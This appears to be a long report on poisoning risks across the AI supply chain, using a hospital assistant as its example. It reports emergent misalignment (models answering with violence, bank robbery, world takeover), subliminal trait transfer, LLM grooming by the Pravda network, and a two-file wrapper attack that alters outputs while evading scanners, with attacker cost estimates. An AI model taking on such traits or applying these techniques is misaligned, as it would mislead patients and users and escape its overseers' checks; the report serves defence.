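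| Scale AI and Mercor | Poor checks at one, stolen data at the other | None, since nobody reported altered training data |

The ByteDance case comes closest to an insider attack on a large AI developer. Reese and colleagues cite Reuters, which cited a Chinese news source. An intern reportedly manipulated code and made unauthorised changes, but it is unclear from the account whether these taught a model anything harmful or only spoiled the training run.

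Hugging Face hosts backdoored language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two for their tests, but these are research specimens, and at least one has a name that reveals what it does. None of the cases in the table involves someone discovering a hidden backdoor in a language model that people were relying on.

### The sceptics' best case

Sceptics can argue that most criminals would rather steal passwords than poison web text, without claiming that inspectors would have found every backdoor. A thief who steals passwords through a compromised software package, as in the LiteLLM attack, is paid within hours. Someone who poisons web text has to wait months for a model to appear, can't see whether the text survived filtering, and may find that post-training has removed its effect.

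Sceptics can also point out that an attacker gains nothing from a backdoor until it is used, and that using it leaves traces. If poisoned agents were sending out confidential files in large numbers, companies would see the connections in their network logs even if they knew nothing about backdoors, and investigators would have traced some back to a model. This is a good reason to doubt that criminals already use backdoors on a large scale.

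The argument is weaker for attackers who are patient or want something other than quick money. A state that plants a backdoor for a future crisis has no reason to use it now. False medical advice or a slight preference for one company's products would not show up in a log as a strange network connection. Companies are also giving agents access to more files and accounts, which makes a backdoor in an agent more valuable to attackers than one in a chatbot.

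Researchers could measure much of this instead of guessing. A separate team could backdoor a few dozen models by different methods, and the researchers could mix these with the most downloaded models from a public site. They could then run several scanners over the whole set and investigate every flag by hand. The share of planted models that the scanners caught would give an estimate of d, at least for similar kinds of backdoors. With that estimate, researchers could judge how strongly a failure to find backdoors in the public models suggests that few exist.

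## Assumptions about where a model's knowledge comes from

Two models can give the same correct answers to 1,000 test questions about medicines even if one learned from pharmacology textbooks and the other from web pages that any outsider can edit. For those questions the source doesn't matter, because a correct dose is just as useful to a nurse wherever the model learned it.

The difference does matter for questions nobody tested, since an outsider may have written the web-trained model's answers to those too. It also matters when the developer trains a new version, because someone may have edited the web pages since the last one. A hospital could safely ignore the difference only if it had tested every question its staff would ever ask and never updated the model.

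The hospital group's assistant gets its knowledge from three sources. The first is material the hospital trained it on, such as the vendor's question-and-answer pairs, and this knowledge is stored in its weights. The assistant inherits much more from other models, through the base model's weights and the examples the teacher model writes. Inherited knowledge is also stored in the weights, but the hospital never saw the text those models learned it from. The assistant may also look up text while answering, and that text never enters the weights.

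| Origin | Example | When an outsider's edit takes effect | How the hospital can correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own training | A ward procedure in a bought answer | At the next fine-tuning | Correct the data and fine-tune again |
| Base or teacher model | A dose that the base model learned from the web | When the hospital adopts a newer version of that model | Fine-tune against the error, or change models |
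| Lookup | A drug page that the assistant opens | The next time the assistant opens the page | Correct or block the page |

One answer can combine all three sources. A reply about a child's paracetamol dose might take the number from a looked-up page, the layout from the hospital's fine-tuning and a warning about liver damage from the base model. Five common beliefs make this easy to overlook.

### "Our fine-tuning data is what the model knows"

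A team that fine-tunes a model can watch its behaviour change, and the fine-tuning data is often the only training text the team has. It is natural to treat that data as the model's knowledge, but the amounts involved show why this is wrong. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its OLMo models. According to Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, one of these models learned from 4,575 billion tokens in pretraining, 34 billion in an intermediate stage and 1.6 billion in post-training. Post-training therefore supplied

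1.6 ÷ 4,611 ≈ 0.035% of the text

If the hospital's 10,000 bought pairs average 200 tokens, they total 2 million tokens, less than a millionth of what such a base model was trained on. A small fine-tuning set can still strongly affect behaviour, but this one can't contain most of the assistant's medical knowledge.

Most teams that use language models are in the hospital's position. According to *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024), practitioners increasingly adapt existing models instead of training new ones. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), researchers interviewed engineers about how they choose a model. Most fine-tuned a downloaded model or built a new one on top of it, and they commonly picked models from companies such as Google and Meta because "the datasets are carefully cleaned".

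These engineers understood that the base model's data mattered, but they relied on the developer's reputation because they couldn't inspect it. Reputation is some evidence of care, but weaker evidence that the data contains no planted text. Cleaning mostly removes badly formed documents, and false rules planted in pretraining can survive a developer's later training.

The belief is correct for subjects that the fine-tuning data covers well, such as the hospital's own forms and procedures. To find out how much other knowledge the model inherits, the hospital can test the base model on its questions before fine-tuning it.

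### "Harmful influence would be visible in the data"

A reader with the right expertise can spot most of the poison described so far. A pharmacist can recognise a false dose, and an engineer may notice a strange string. The clearest exception is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait.

Cloud and co-workers released the first study of this effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* describes how they instructed a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to owls, then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student chose owls more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher.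 Harmful traits also passed through filtered data. One student recommended murdering a user's husband in his sleep after being told that she had had enough of him.

The effect typically requires the teacher and student to derive from the same underlying model. A likely reason is that a preference for owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates. A student with nearly the same weights can imitate those numbers by changing its weights in a similar way, which also gives it a preference for owls. In an unrelated model, the change that best reproduces the numbers may have nothing to do with owls. This explanation is only partial, and Nature Asia's summary of the study says that the mechanism is unclear and that the tested traits, such as favourite animals, were simple.

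Later work suggests that the teacher and student don't always need to share an origin. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) says that the effect is most consistent between models with the same origin, but cites a study in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary language can carry a trait between different architectures, and that earlier attempts' use of numbers may explain why they mostly failed. The hospital's teacher model writes ordinary medical prose on many subjects, so choosing a base model from a different company would reduce the risk but not remove it.

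### How fragile is subliminal learning?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular training method. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin tables of numbers, the rank r sets how thin they are, and α controls the size of the correction. For a block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536.

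When the researchers trained open models on numbers generated by teacher models, the teachers' preferences transferred most strongly at intermediate ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and Llama 3.1 didn't show it at all.

The effect also depended on the instructions that precede a conversation. In one test, researchers trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, under an instruction that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers to questions about its preferences. When the instruction called it Qwen instead, it mentioned them in only 0.9%, compared with 8.9% before training.

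This makes subliminal learning an unreliable tool for an attacker, who would have to guess the buyer's training settings and instructions. The hospital may still be exposed, because small teams often use LoRA to save money and may well keep the same instructions for training and use. Cloud and co-workers also found the effect through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but its method is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the LoRA explanation applies.

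Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that an attacker could fine-tune a model with a hidden goal and have it write training data that others find useful. If someone trained the same base model on that data, their model might acquire the goal. This is a plausible extension of the experiments, but a hidden goal is much more complex than a favourite animal.

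A student model may pick up hidden traits without training on text a teacher model wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student wrote its own practice answers and a judge model scored them. The judge's traits could pass to the student through the scores alone. A search of the training text would find nothing from the judge, because the judge wrote none of it.

### Narrow bad examples with broad effects

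Emergent misalignment challenges the belief that harm is visible in a different way. Betley et al. (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some about harming people and taking over the world.

OpenAI researchers reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), and also got it by training models on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

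To find the cause of the misalignment, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that each tend to correspond to a recognisable pattern in text. They identified the features that had become more active after fine-tuning, then strengthened each one in the original model and weakened it in the misaligned models. The most influential feature had responded during pretraining mainly to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

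Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, along with its other habits. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that the same training weakens features linked to being a helpful assistant. On this account, fine-tuning brings out behaviour that the base model had mostly learned already. As evidence for this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning helped to predict how badly it would answer afterwards.

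### Does emergent misalignment replicate?

Whether training makes a model misaligned depends on the model, the data and the test questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the misalignment caused by training GPT-4o on insecure code, then tried 12 open models. Only two became misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping the training early usually avoided the problem. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, an earlier saved copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task without becoming misaligned.

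Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues had no such difficulty with smaller models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time after training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Advice may be more effective than code at causing misalignment, as it also was for Wang and colleagues. The choice of test questions also affects the rate. Vetter and colleagues used eight questions from the original study. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and co-workers had chosen these because they produced interesting behaviour. In the original study, the rate was 20% on those eight questions but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

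*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. It produced misalignment that a few good examples seemed to remove at once, but most of that quick recovery resulted from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Wang and colleagues repaired their model with only 120 examples of secure code, so it would be worth checking whether answer length played a part there too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) compared eight open models and found the two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, the least susceptible, though newer models were not consistently safer across the whole group.

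Emergent misalignment takes much more bad data than a backdoor. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it appeared when 25% of health answers or 75% of code examples were bad. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck* (2025) reports a sharp drop in safety and performance at 10%, but it compares its models with the original GPT-4o, so the fine-tuning itself may account for part of the drop. Ninety false answers planted among the hospital's 10,000 pairs would be only 0.9% of the data, which could teach the assistant those falsehoods but would probably not turn it malicious. A vendor whose careless writers got a quarter of their answers subtly wrong might accidentally cause emergent misalignment.

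Emergent misalignment is a weaker objection to the belief than it first appears, because a programmer or pharmacist who read the examples could have seen that they were wrong, though not how widely the damage would spread. Reading the data is still worthwhile against everything except subliminal learning, which leaves no visible sign in the data.

### "Good test scores show sound knowledge"

A model that does well on a medical benchmark has learned a lot of medicine. In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and co-workers tested whether such benchmarks would also reveal planted misinformation. They inserted AI-written medical falsehoods into The Pile, a widely used public training dataset.

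Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the main figures. In one experiment, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with false claims about vaccines:

1,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000 = 0.001%

The falsehoods filled 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%, yet the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. Tangermann's headline says that this amount of misinformation compromises the whole model, which is a strong description of a 4.8% rise. Later training might also weaken the effect, as it did with the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted.

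The benchmark result is easier to understand with an example. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, ten of them about vaccines, and the poison makes the model get one more of those ten wrong. Its score falls by 0.1 percentage points. For a model that normally gets 80% right, the standard error from the choice of questions is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

so nobody would notice. The format can hide the problem as well. A model may choose the right option in a multiple-choice test but repeat a false claim when it writes freely to a patient.

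Alber and co-workers proposed a screen that checks a model's output instead of its test scores. It compares medical claims with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone, where the research team works, reports that the screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation and can run on ordinary computers.

But about 8% of the harmful content still got through, and the 91.9% figure doesn't count false alarms. The hospital would also need to know whether the graph covers the questions its staff ask, since a database of drugs and diseases may not list the right dose for a child with kidney disease.

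A high score is good evidence about the subjects a test covers in depth. The hospital would learn more about a model's knowledge of vaccines from several hundred open questions on the subject than from a general medical exam. But in the opening thought experiment, the textbook model and the web model would both pass either test until somebody edited the pages and the developer retrained.

### "Claims repeated by many sources are reliable"

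If ten doctors separately report the same side effect, it is probably real. If one report doubles the odds that a claim is true, ten independent reports multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Ten copies of one report only double the odds, because the copies add no new evidence. A language model learns from text without checking who copied whom, so someone who can publish many copies of a claim may be able to make it look well supported.

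The Pravda network appears to be an attempt to do this. It consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, attributed 3.6 million articles to it in 2024. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also found links to the network in Wikipedia's source lists and in the notes that users of X attach to misleading posts.

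In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots more than human readers, a practice now known as LLM grooming. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on the network's claims and reported in March that they repeated the claims in 33% of answers.

### Did the claims come from training or from live search?

News reports often confused training data with live search. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline but quotes a NewsGuard passage about "retrieved data", which suggests live search. The AI Incident Database reproduces a summary that keeps the two apart. NewsGuard's claim there concerns what chatbots write, while the American Sunlight Project says the network was probably flooding training data.

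The Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review then published an audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids*, that disputed the idea of grooming. In April 2025, researchers gave 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each prompt four times from each of two countries, for 416 responses in total. Only 21 responses (5%) supported a false claim. Links to the Pravda network appeared in 34 responses (8%), but were used to support a falsehood in only four of them.

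The researchers blame data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have published little about, so a search returns whatever exists. All 34 responses with Pravda links came from prompts about narrow or obscure claims. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

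The criticism helps explain why 33% and 5% are so far apart, but the audit is not strong evidence against grooming. Its 416 responses came from only 13 prompts, and repeating a prompt adds little information about other claims. Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together, because a propagandist who wants to be quoted has good reason to write about subjects nobody else covers. The researchers acknowledge that people may create data voids artificially.

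A later audit also found few links to the Pravda network. For *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the research organisation ISD put 300 queries to four chatbots in five languages. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of responses, but only two links came from the Pravda network. The share of responses with Russian state-attributed sources was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. *Talking points* concludes that nobody can assess large-scale grooming without better access to data.

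When a chatbot's answer includes a link, the chatbot usually found the page through live search. The Misinformation Review team found no invented web addresses, so the models probably weren't producing the Pravda links from memory. Poisoned training data would more often produce a false claim with no link, which counting links can't detect. A better test would be to ask the same model the same questions with search switched off. Claims that disappeared would have come from search. If any remained, researchers could ask the same questions of an older model whose training data predates those claims.

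So far, the Pravda network is good evidence that copied claims can reach users through search, but not that they have changed any model's weights. Agreement between sources is still some evidence for a claim if the sources gathered their information separately. Checking this requires tracing where each source got the claim, which is much harder than counting pages.

### "We can ask the model, or trace its answer"

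There is little reason to expect a model to say accurately where it learned a fact, even though people often can. Each training example changes the weights slightly, but training doesn't store the document's address with the fact. When asked for a source, a model writes a plausible reply, and the source it names may not have influenced the answer. Researchers have trained models to cite their pretraining documents, but this requires changes to the training process.

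An answer can be easier to trace when the assistant searches the web, because its software can record which pages it opened. But those pages may not be the reason for the answer. *LLMs grooming or data voids* notes that chatbots often cite sources that contradict what they have written.

Asking a model about its own traits is also unreliable. An engineer who asked the wolf-loving student about its preferences under the wrong instruction would have found nothing unusual. Self-reports can still be useful, since some of the misaligned models that Wang and colleagues trained to reason in writing mentioned that they were playing a "bad boy" character. Engineers should investigate an admission like that, but they should not be reassured by a denial.

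### What a tracing tool can show

Tracing tools search the training data instead of asking the model. OLMoTrace takes an answer from an OLMo model and finds passages in it that occur word for word in the model's 4.6 trillion training tokens. The search is fast because it uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. Finding a phrase in a sorted list of that length takes about log₂(4.6 trillion) ≈ 42 comparisons.

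For each answer, the tool keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds. If OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a web page from the training data that contains the same words and judge whether to trust it.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer or supports it. A common sentence may appear in hundreds of documents, and the model might have written it without any one of them. The model may also have learned the fact from a page that used different words, which an exact search can't find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured this weakness on program code. When researchers renamed the variables in a piece of code, OLMoTrace could still trace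 fragments of seven tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it did far worse than a method built to tolerate such changes. A planted medical claim would be similarly hard to trace if a developer had paraphrased it.

To establish a cause, researchers have to ask what would have happened without the document. *TRAK* (2023) describes this task as finding the training examples that cause a model to produce a given fact. One way to define the effect of a document z on an answer is

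effect of z = P(answer, trained on all the data) − P(answer, trained on all the data except z)

Measuring each document's effect on a model directly would mean training a new model for every document, and OLMo's training data has about 3.2 billion of them. Researchers can estimate the effect without retraining, but Liu and colleagues consider one classical approach, influence functions, too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. If an attacker planted 300 documents and 250 are enough to poison the model, removing any one changes almost nothing, so the investigator also has to consider the documents as a group.

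Vetter and colleagues showed that a document relevant to a model's behavior can easily be mistaken for its cause. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features behind emergent misalignment, using a public collection because the real training data of their models is undisclosed. The search found many stories about villains and domination, but fine-tuning models on these human-written documents did not reliably make them misaligned. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material had a clear effect. The subject matter alone was therefore not enough, and either the question-and-answer format or the model-written style must have contributed.

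The hospital can often work out which of the three origins a false dose came from, even when nobody can identify the document responsible. Its engineers first repeat the question with lookup switched off. If the false dose remains, they put the question to the base model to check whether the assistant inherited the error from it. If only the fine-tuned assistant gives the false dose, they search the hospital's own training data, where 10,000 pairs are few enough to check for reworded copies as well as exact ones. They should keep the instructions the same and repeat each question several times, because a planted claim may appear only in some contexts or some of the time.

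## Applying supply-chain controls across the whole pipeline

Staff may act on a false dose before an engineer traces it to its origin. A supply-chain-aware team therefore treats every outside input as something another party can change, and places a control where each input enters the system.

The common alternative is to assemble the system first and scan the finished model. That needs no cooperation from suppliers, but by then training has mixed all the sources into one set of weights. If a scanner flags the hospital group's assistant, the hospital still doesn't know which part to replace. If it flags nothing, the assistant may still contain a kind of backdoor the scanner can't detect. A pharmacist who finds a false dose in the vendor's question-and-answer pairs before training knows which supplier it came from. However, most of the base model's training happens before the hospital downloads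 it, so scanning its weights is one of the few checks available.

### Nine steps for the hospital

The numbers in the middle column refer to the five conditions poison must meet: it gets in (1), survives curation (2), is plentiful enough (3), outlasts later training (4) and goes unnoticed (5).

| Step | Condition it works against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List every outside input | None directly | Inputs that nobody reports |
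| Rank them by who can alter them | None directly | Parties that nobody knows about |
| Fix and quarantine copies | 1, for changes made after the copy | Poison already in the copy |
| Screen the copies | 2 and 3 | Poison that reads like ordinary text |
| Record derivations | 5, once somebody finds a bad source | Sources that a supplier hid |
| Set supplier terms | 1, 3 and 5 | Free inputs that come without a contract |
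| Test before release | 5 | Triggers that testers never type |
| Watch the system in use | 5 | Harm that looks like an ordinary mistake |
| Keep clean checkpoints | 4, after discovery | Poison older than the oldest checkpoint |

### Listing and ranking the inputs

The hospital's list starts with the four parts that go into training: the base model, the public medical dataset, the vendor's pairs and the teacher model's examples. It should also include the web pages the assistant looks up, the software, the script that turns a question into a prompt, and the settings files that came with the base model. The drug reference and the test questions belong on the list too, but are easy to forget because staff think of them as controls. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that comparing a model's results with reference data is useless if the reference data is poisoned. Plexal and GCSCC add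 AI tools that employees use unofficially, which a list based on purchase records would miss.

The base model is the most exposed, since anyone who can publish on the web may have contributed to its training text. The public dataset comes next because part of it comes from an open forum. The teacher's examples depend on one company and its suppliers, and the bought pairs depend on about 100 writers whom the vendor can identify.

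This ranking shows how little to trust each input, but not where to spend money. The hospital can do little about the base model's training text beyond choosing the developer carefully and testing the model. Each hour a pharmacist spends checking the bought pairs can remove errors, even though that input ranks last.

### Copying, quarantining and screening

The hospital records the exact version and hash of each file, then trains only on that copy. It can't do this with the teacher model, which runs on another company's computers and may change from day to day. It can instead generate all the teacher's examples in one dated batch, record the batch's hash, and train only on that batch.

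The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping outside data on isolated machines, scanning it there, and moving it to internal systems only after it passes. Isolation protects the hospital's network from malicious code in a file. A waiting period also helps, because other users may report a problem before the hospital trains on the data.

The public dataset has 60,000 questions, and reading them all at two minutes each would take a pharmacist 2,000 hours. A random 5% sample takes 100 hours. If the dataset contains 90 planted entries, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

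1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 99%

A pharmacist who recognises one planted entry can search the rest of the file for others like it. With only five planted entries, the chance falls to about 23%, but that few are also less likely to create a backdoor.

### Records and supplier terms

Recording where files came from is not enough, because an attacker can strengthen poison without changing any file. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, points to mixture weights, the settings that determine how often training draws on each source. Suppose the hospital's engineers set the forum questions to make up 5% of training examples, and an intruder raises this to 20%. If the forum questions include 20 planted examples that the model would have processed once each, it now processes them about four times each. Repeated examples may have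 less effect than new ones, but hash checks won't detect the change because the files are the same. The Coalition therefore recommends also protecting the record of these settings cryptographically.

The hospital has to agree supplier terms before the first delivery, even though they come sixth in the table. A buyer also has to be willing to leave a supplier. In Plexal and GCSCC's survey, five of the 18 respondents (28%) reported that their organisation had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems.

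### Testing, watching and rolling back

The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a test that involves training several models on different subsets of the data and comparing them. The hospital could fine-tune three extra versions of its assistant, each without a different one of the three fine-tuning sources. If a false dose disappears only from the version without the vendor's pairs, those pairs are probably responsible. The test fails if another source contains the same falsehood, and it won't reveal a backdoor unless a question contains the trigger. The agency accepts that the extra training may be impractical for lower-risk systems.

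Once the assistant is in use, the hospital can monitor what the software does as well as what the assistant writes. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests recording which files and network connections a system normally uses, then flagging departures from that pattern. This would probably raise more false alarms for a general-purpose agent, whose normal activity is much more varied, than for an assistant that should contact only a drug reference and a few lookup sites.

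Suppose the hospital has saved checkpoints of its assistant from January, April and June, and learns in July that somebody began adding false doses to the forum in March. It can quickly restore the January version, then retrain a newer one without the affected posts. This works only if the hospital also kept the software and settings that the January version needs. Staff lose whatever the assistant learned after January.

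Attackers can target checkpoints too. The Coalition describes an insider who alters the latest checkpoint during a long training run and then forces a restart, so that training continues from the altered copy. It recommends signing every checkpoint and verifying the signature before using it. A correctly signed checkpoint may still be poisoned without anyone knowing. If the base model learned a false rule two years ago, every version the hospital has saved may contain it.

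No step reliably breaks the fourth condition before somebody discovers the poison. The Australian guidance suggests fine-tuning a model, or pruning it by removing some of its weights, to disrupt malicious changes. In the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning on clean data removed some backdoors but left others almost intact, so it may help, but the hospital should not rely on it.

### What a tenfold better filter achieves

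Graf and colleagues' estimate for planted web comments shows how much one stronger control can help. In their test, 5.5% of pages whose planted comment had survived text extraction also passed the developer's filters. If the base model's developer cut that to 0.55%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try ten times as many pages:

Before: 250 ÷ (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 190,000 pages

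After: 250 ÷ (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.0055) ≈ 1,900,000 pages

With the better filter, the attacker has to place about 63,000 comments instead of about 6,300. Graf and colleagues considered up to a million attempted pages feasible with automated commenting, so the attack would go somewhat beyond that range. A large campaign would be more expensive but still possible.

How much genuine data the developer loses depends on the filtering method. The filters in the study keep or remove whole pages, so making them strict enough to remove nine tenths of the poisoned pages would probably also remove about nine tenths of the genuine pages with comments. Filtering comments separately, as Graf and colleagues suggest, would preserve the articles.

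### Why two controls may be no better than one

Suppose the developer adds a second screen which, when tested alone, also lets through only a tenth of poisoned pages. It is tempting to multiply again and conclude that the attacker now needs 19 million pages. The correct formula is

P(passes both) = P(passes the first) × P(passes the second, given that it passed the first)

The last term is 10% if the screens fail independently, which gives an answer of 19 million, but 100% if the second screen misses the same pages as the first, which leaves the answer at 1.9 million. The original calculation avoids this problem because Graf and colleagues measured each rate on pages that had passed the previous stage.

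Controls often fail together. Two screens that look for odd strings will both miss a false claim in ordinary prose, and an attacker who can test the screens will choose text that passes both. If a pharmacist and the hospital's automatic output check use the same drug reference, both will repeat its errors. One stolen administrator password may let an intruder switch off a filter, edit the log and replace a checkpoint.

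A team can measure the combined effect of its screens by adding harmless marked examples at the start of the pipeline and counting how many reach the end. If 1,000 go in, 100 pass the first screen and 90 of those pass the second, the survival rate is 9%, not the 1% expected if the screens were independent and each passed 10%. The marked examples have to resemble the poison the team is worried about, or the test will underestimate how much gets through.

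### Government and industry guidance

The Australian-led guidance, published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, is mainly for organisations that buy or adapt AI. The Coalition for Secure AI covers training and storage in more detail. Google's advice is shorter. *Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025) recommends starting with records of basic facts, such as who trained or changed a model and which datasets went into it.

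All three recommend provenance records, integrity checks, and a bill of materials or similar document that travels with the model. Chuvakin puts more emphasis on usability because developers ignore security measures that are hard to use, and cites GPG keys, a long-established tool for encryption and signatures, as an example.

They are vague about how much detail is enough. Chuvakin asks whether a record should name a dataset or every item in it, but doesn't answer. The answer would matter a great deal in a recall. If the record named only the medical dataset, the hospital would have to suspect all 60,000 questions, whereas a record for each item would let it identify those from the forum.

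The advice also differs on models without records. The Coalition recommends policies that block the release of any model without proper provenance, while the Australian guidance tells buyers to look for models with an AI bill of materials. If provenance on model-sharing sites is still as incomplete as researchers found in 2023, the Coalition's rule, taken literally, would exclude many free models. The Australian guidance is easier to comply with, but it lets a hospital use an undocumented model whenever it can't find a documented one.

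Some of the Australian advice fits ordinary software better than AI. One suggestion is that developers release a model's components with instructions, so that users can build the model themselves and verify it with a checksum. That can work for packaging or converting a model, but not for training, because training rarely produces the same weights twice.

The evidence behind the guidance is thin. The Australian document reports that research from 2025 found "several organisations" had suffered data poisoning, but gives no number or names. The Coalition calls provenance one of the most effective defences against data poisoning but gives no measurements to support this. The compromised models that Chuvakin mentions contained dangerous code, so they are examples of malware, not poisoned weights.

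Integrity checks need little further evidence, because the mathematics of hashes and signatures establishes what they can detect. The case for provenance records is less certain. They help a team find everything derived from a bad source, but it is an open question whether organisations that keep them have fewer poisoned models. The Australian guidance advises users to assess security tools for themselves, because a tool's effectiveness can be hard to verify.

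### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions poisoning. It requires high-risk systems to have measures, "where appropriate", "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data and pre-trained components. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the article sets no minimum amount of screening or testing. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. This requirement would matter if the hospital retrained its assistant on staff conversations.

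Article 10 covers training data more generally. Developers of high-risk systems must manage where their data comes from and how they collect and prepare it, and their datasets must be as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. This amounts to a basic duty to keep lineage records. However, a dataset can pass every reasonable quality check and still contain a few planted examples.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, listed in Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026),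 cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons compliance had become harder than expected.

The duties fall on a system's provider, and a hospital that builds an assistant and puts it into service under its own name is the provider. Whether they apply depends on the system's purpose. Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage, so the hospital's triage model would probably come under the rules in December 2027, but an assistant for procedures and paperwork probably would not. If the hospital intended the assistant to recommend treatment for individual patients, it might count as a medical device and fall under the 2028 date. The law might therefore require protection against poisoning for only one of the two systems, even though both learn from the same symptom questions.

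*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses Article 55, which sets separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must provide adequate cybersecurity, but Article 55 doesn't mention poisoning. The 2026 postponement didn't affect these rules. They help a hospital only if its base model is capable enough to qualify.

The Australian-led guidance is advisory, but some binding rules outside the EU partly overlap with it. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require developers to use data and base models from lawful sources and to check samples of labelled data for accuracy. US law requires makers of connected medical devices to give the regulator a list of software components, but does not specifically require them to list training datasets.

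### Two files that are harmless apart

Checking each input separately is not always enough. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that uses two of the small files distributed with a model: a settings file and a wrapper, which is a script that turns the user's question into a prompt and formats the answer. When the two files match in a particular way, the wrapper changes the answer after the model has written it.

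The attack changes neither the training data nor the weights, so it is not model poisoning in the sense used here. Users would hardly notice the difference, since either way they see a bad answer from an assistant they trust. The AI Act's wording on poisoning does not cover the attack either, although Article 15's general duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs probably would.

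The researchers tried the attack on 15 models, using harmless changes such as an added banner or disclaimer. They compared four arrangements: two clean files, an altered settings file alone, an altered script alone, and a matching pair. Either altered file could change answers on its own, but only if it contained a readable instruction or marker that a scanner for that type of file could find. In the matching pair, the settings file contained only what looked like ordinary hash values, and the scanners flagged nothing in the script. A working demonstration on Hugging Face triggered no security warning.

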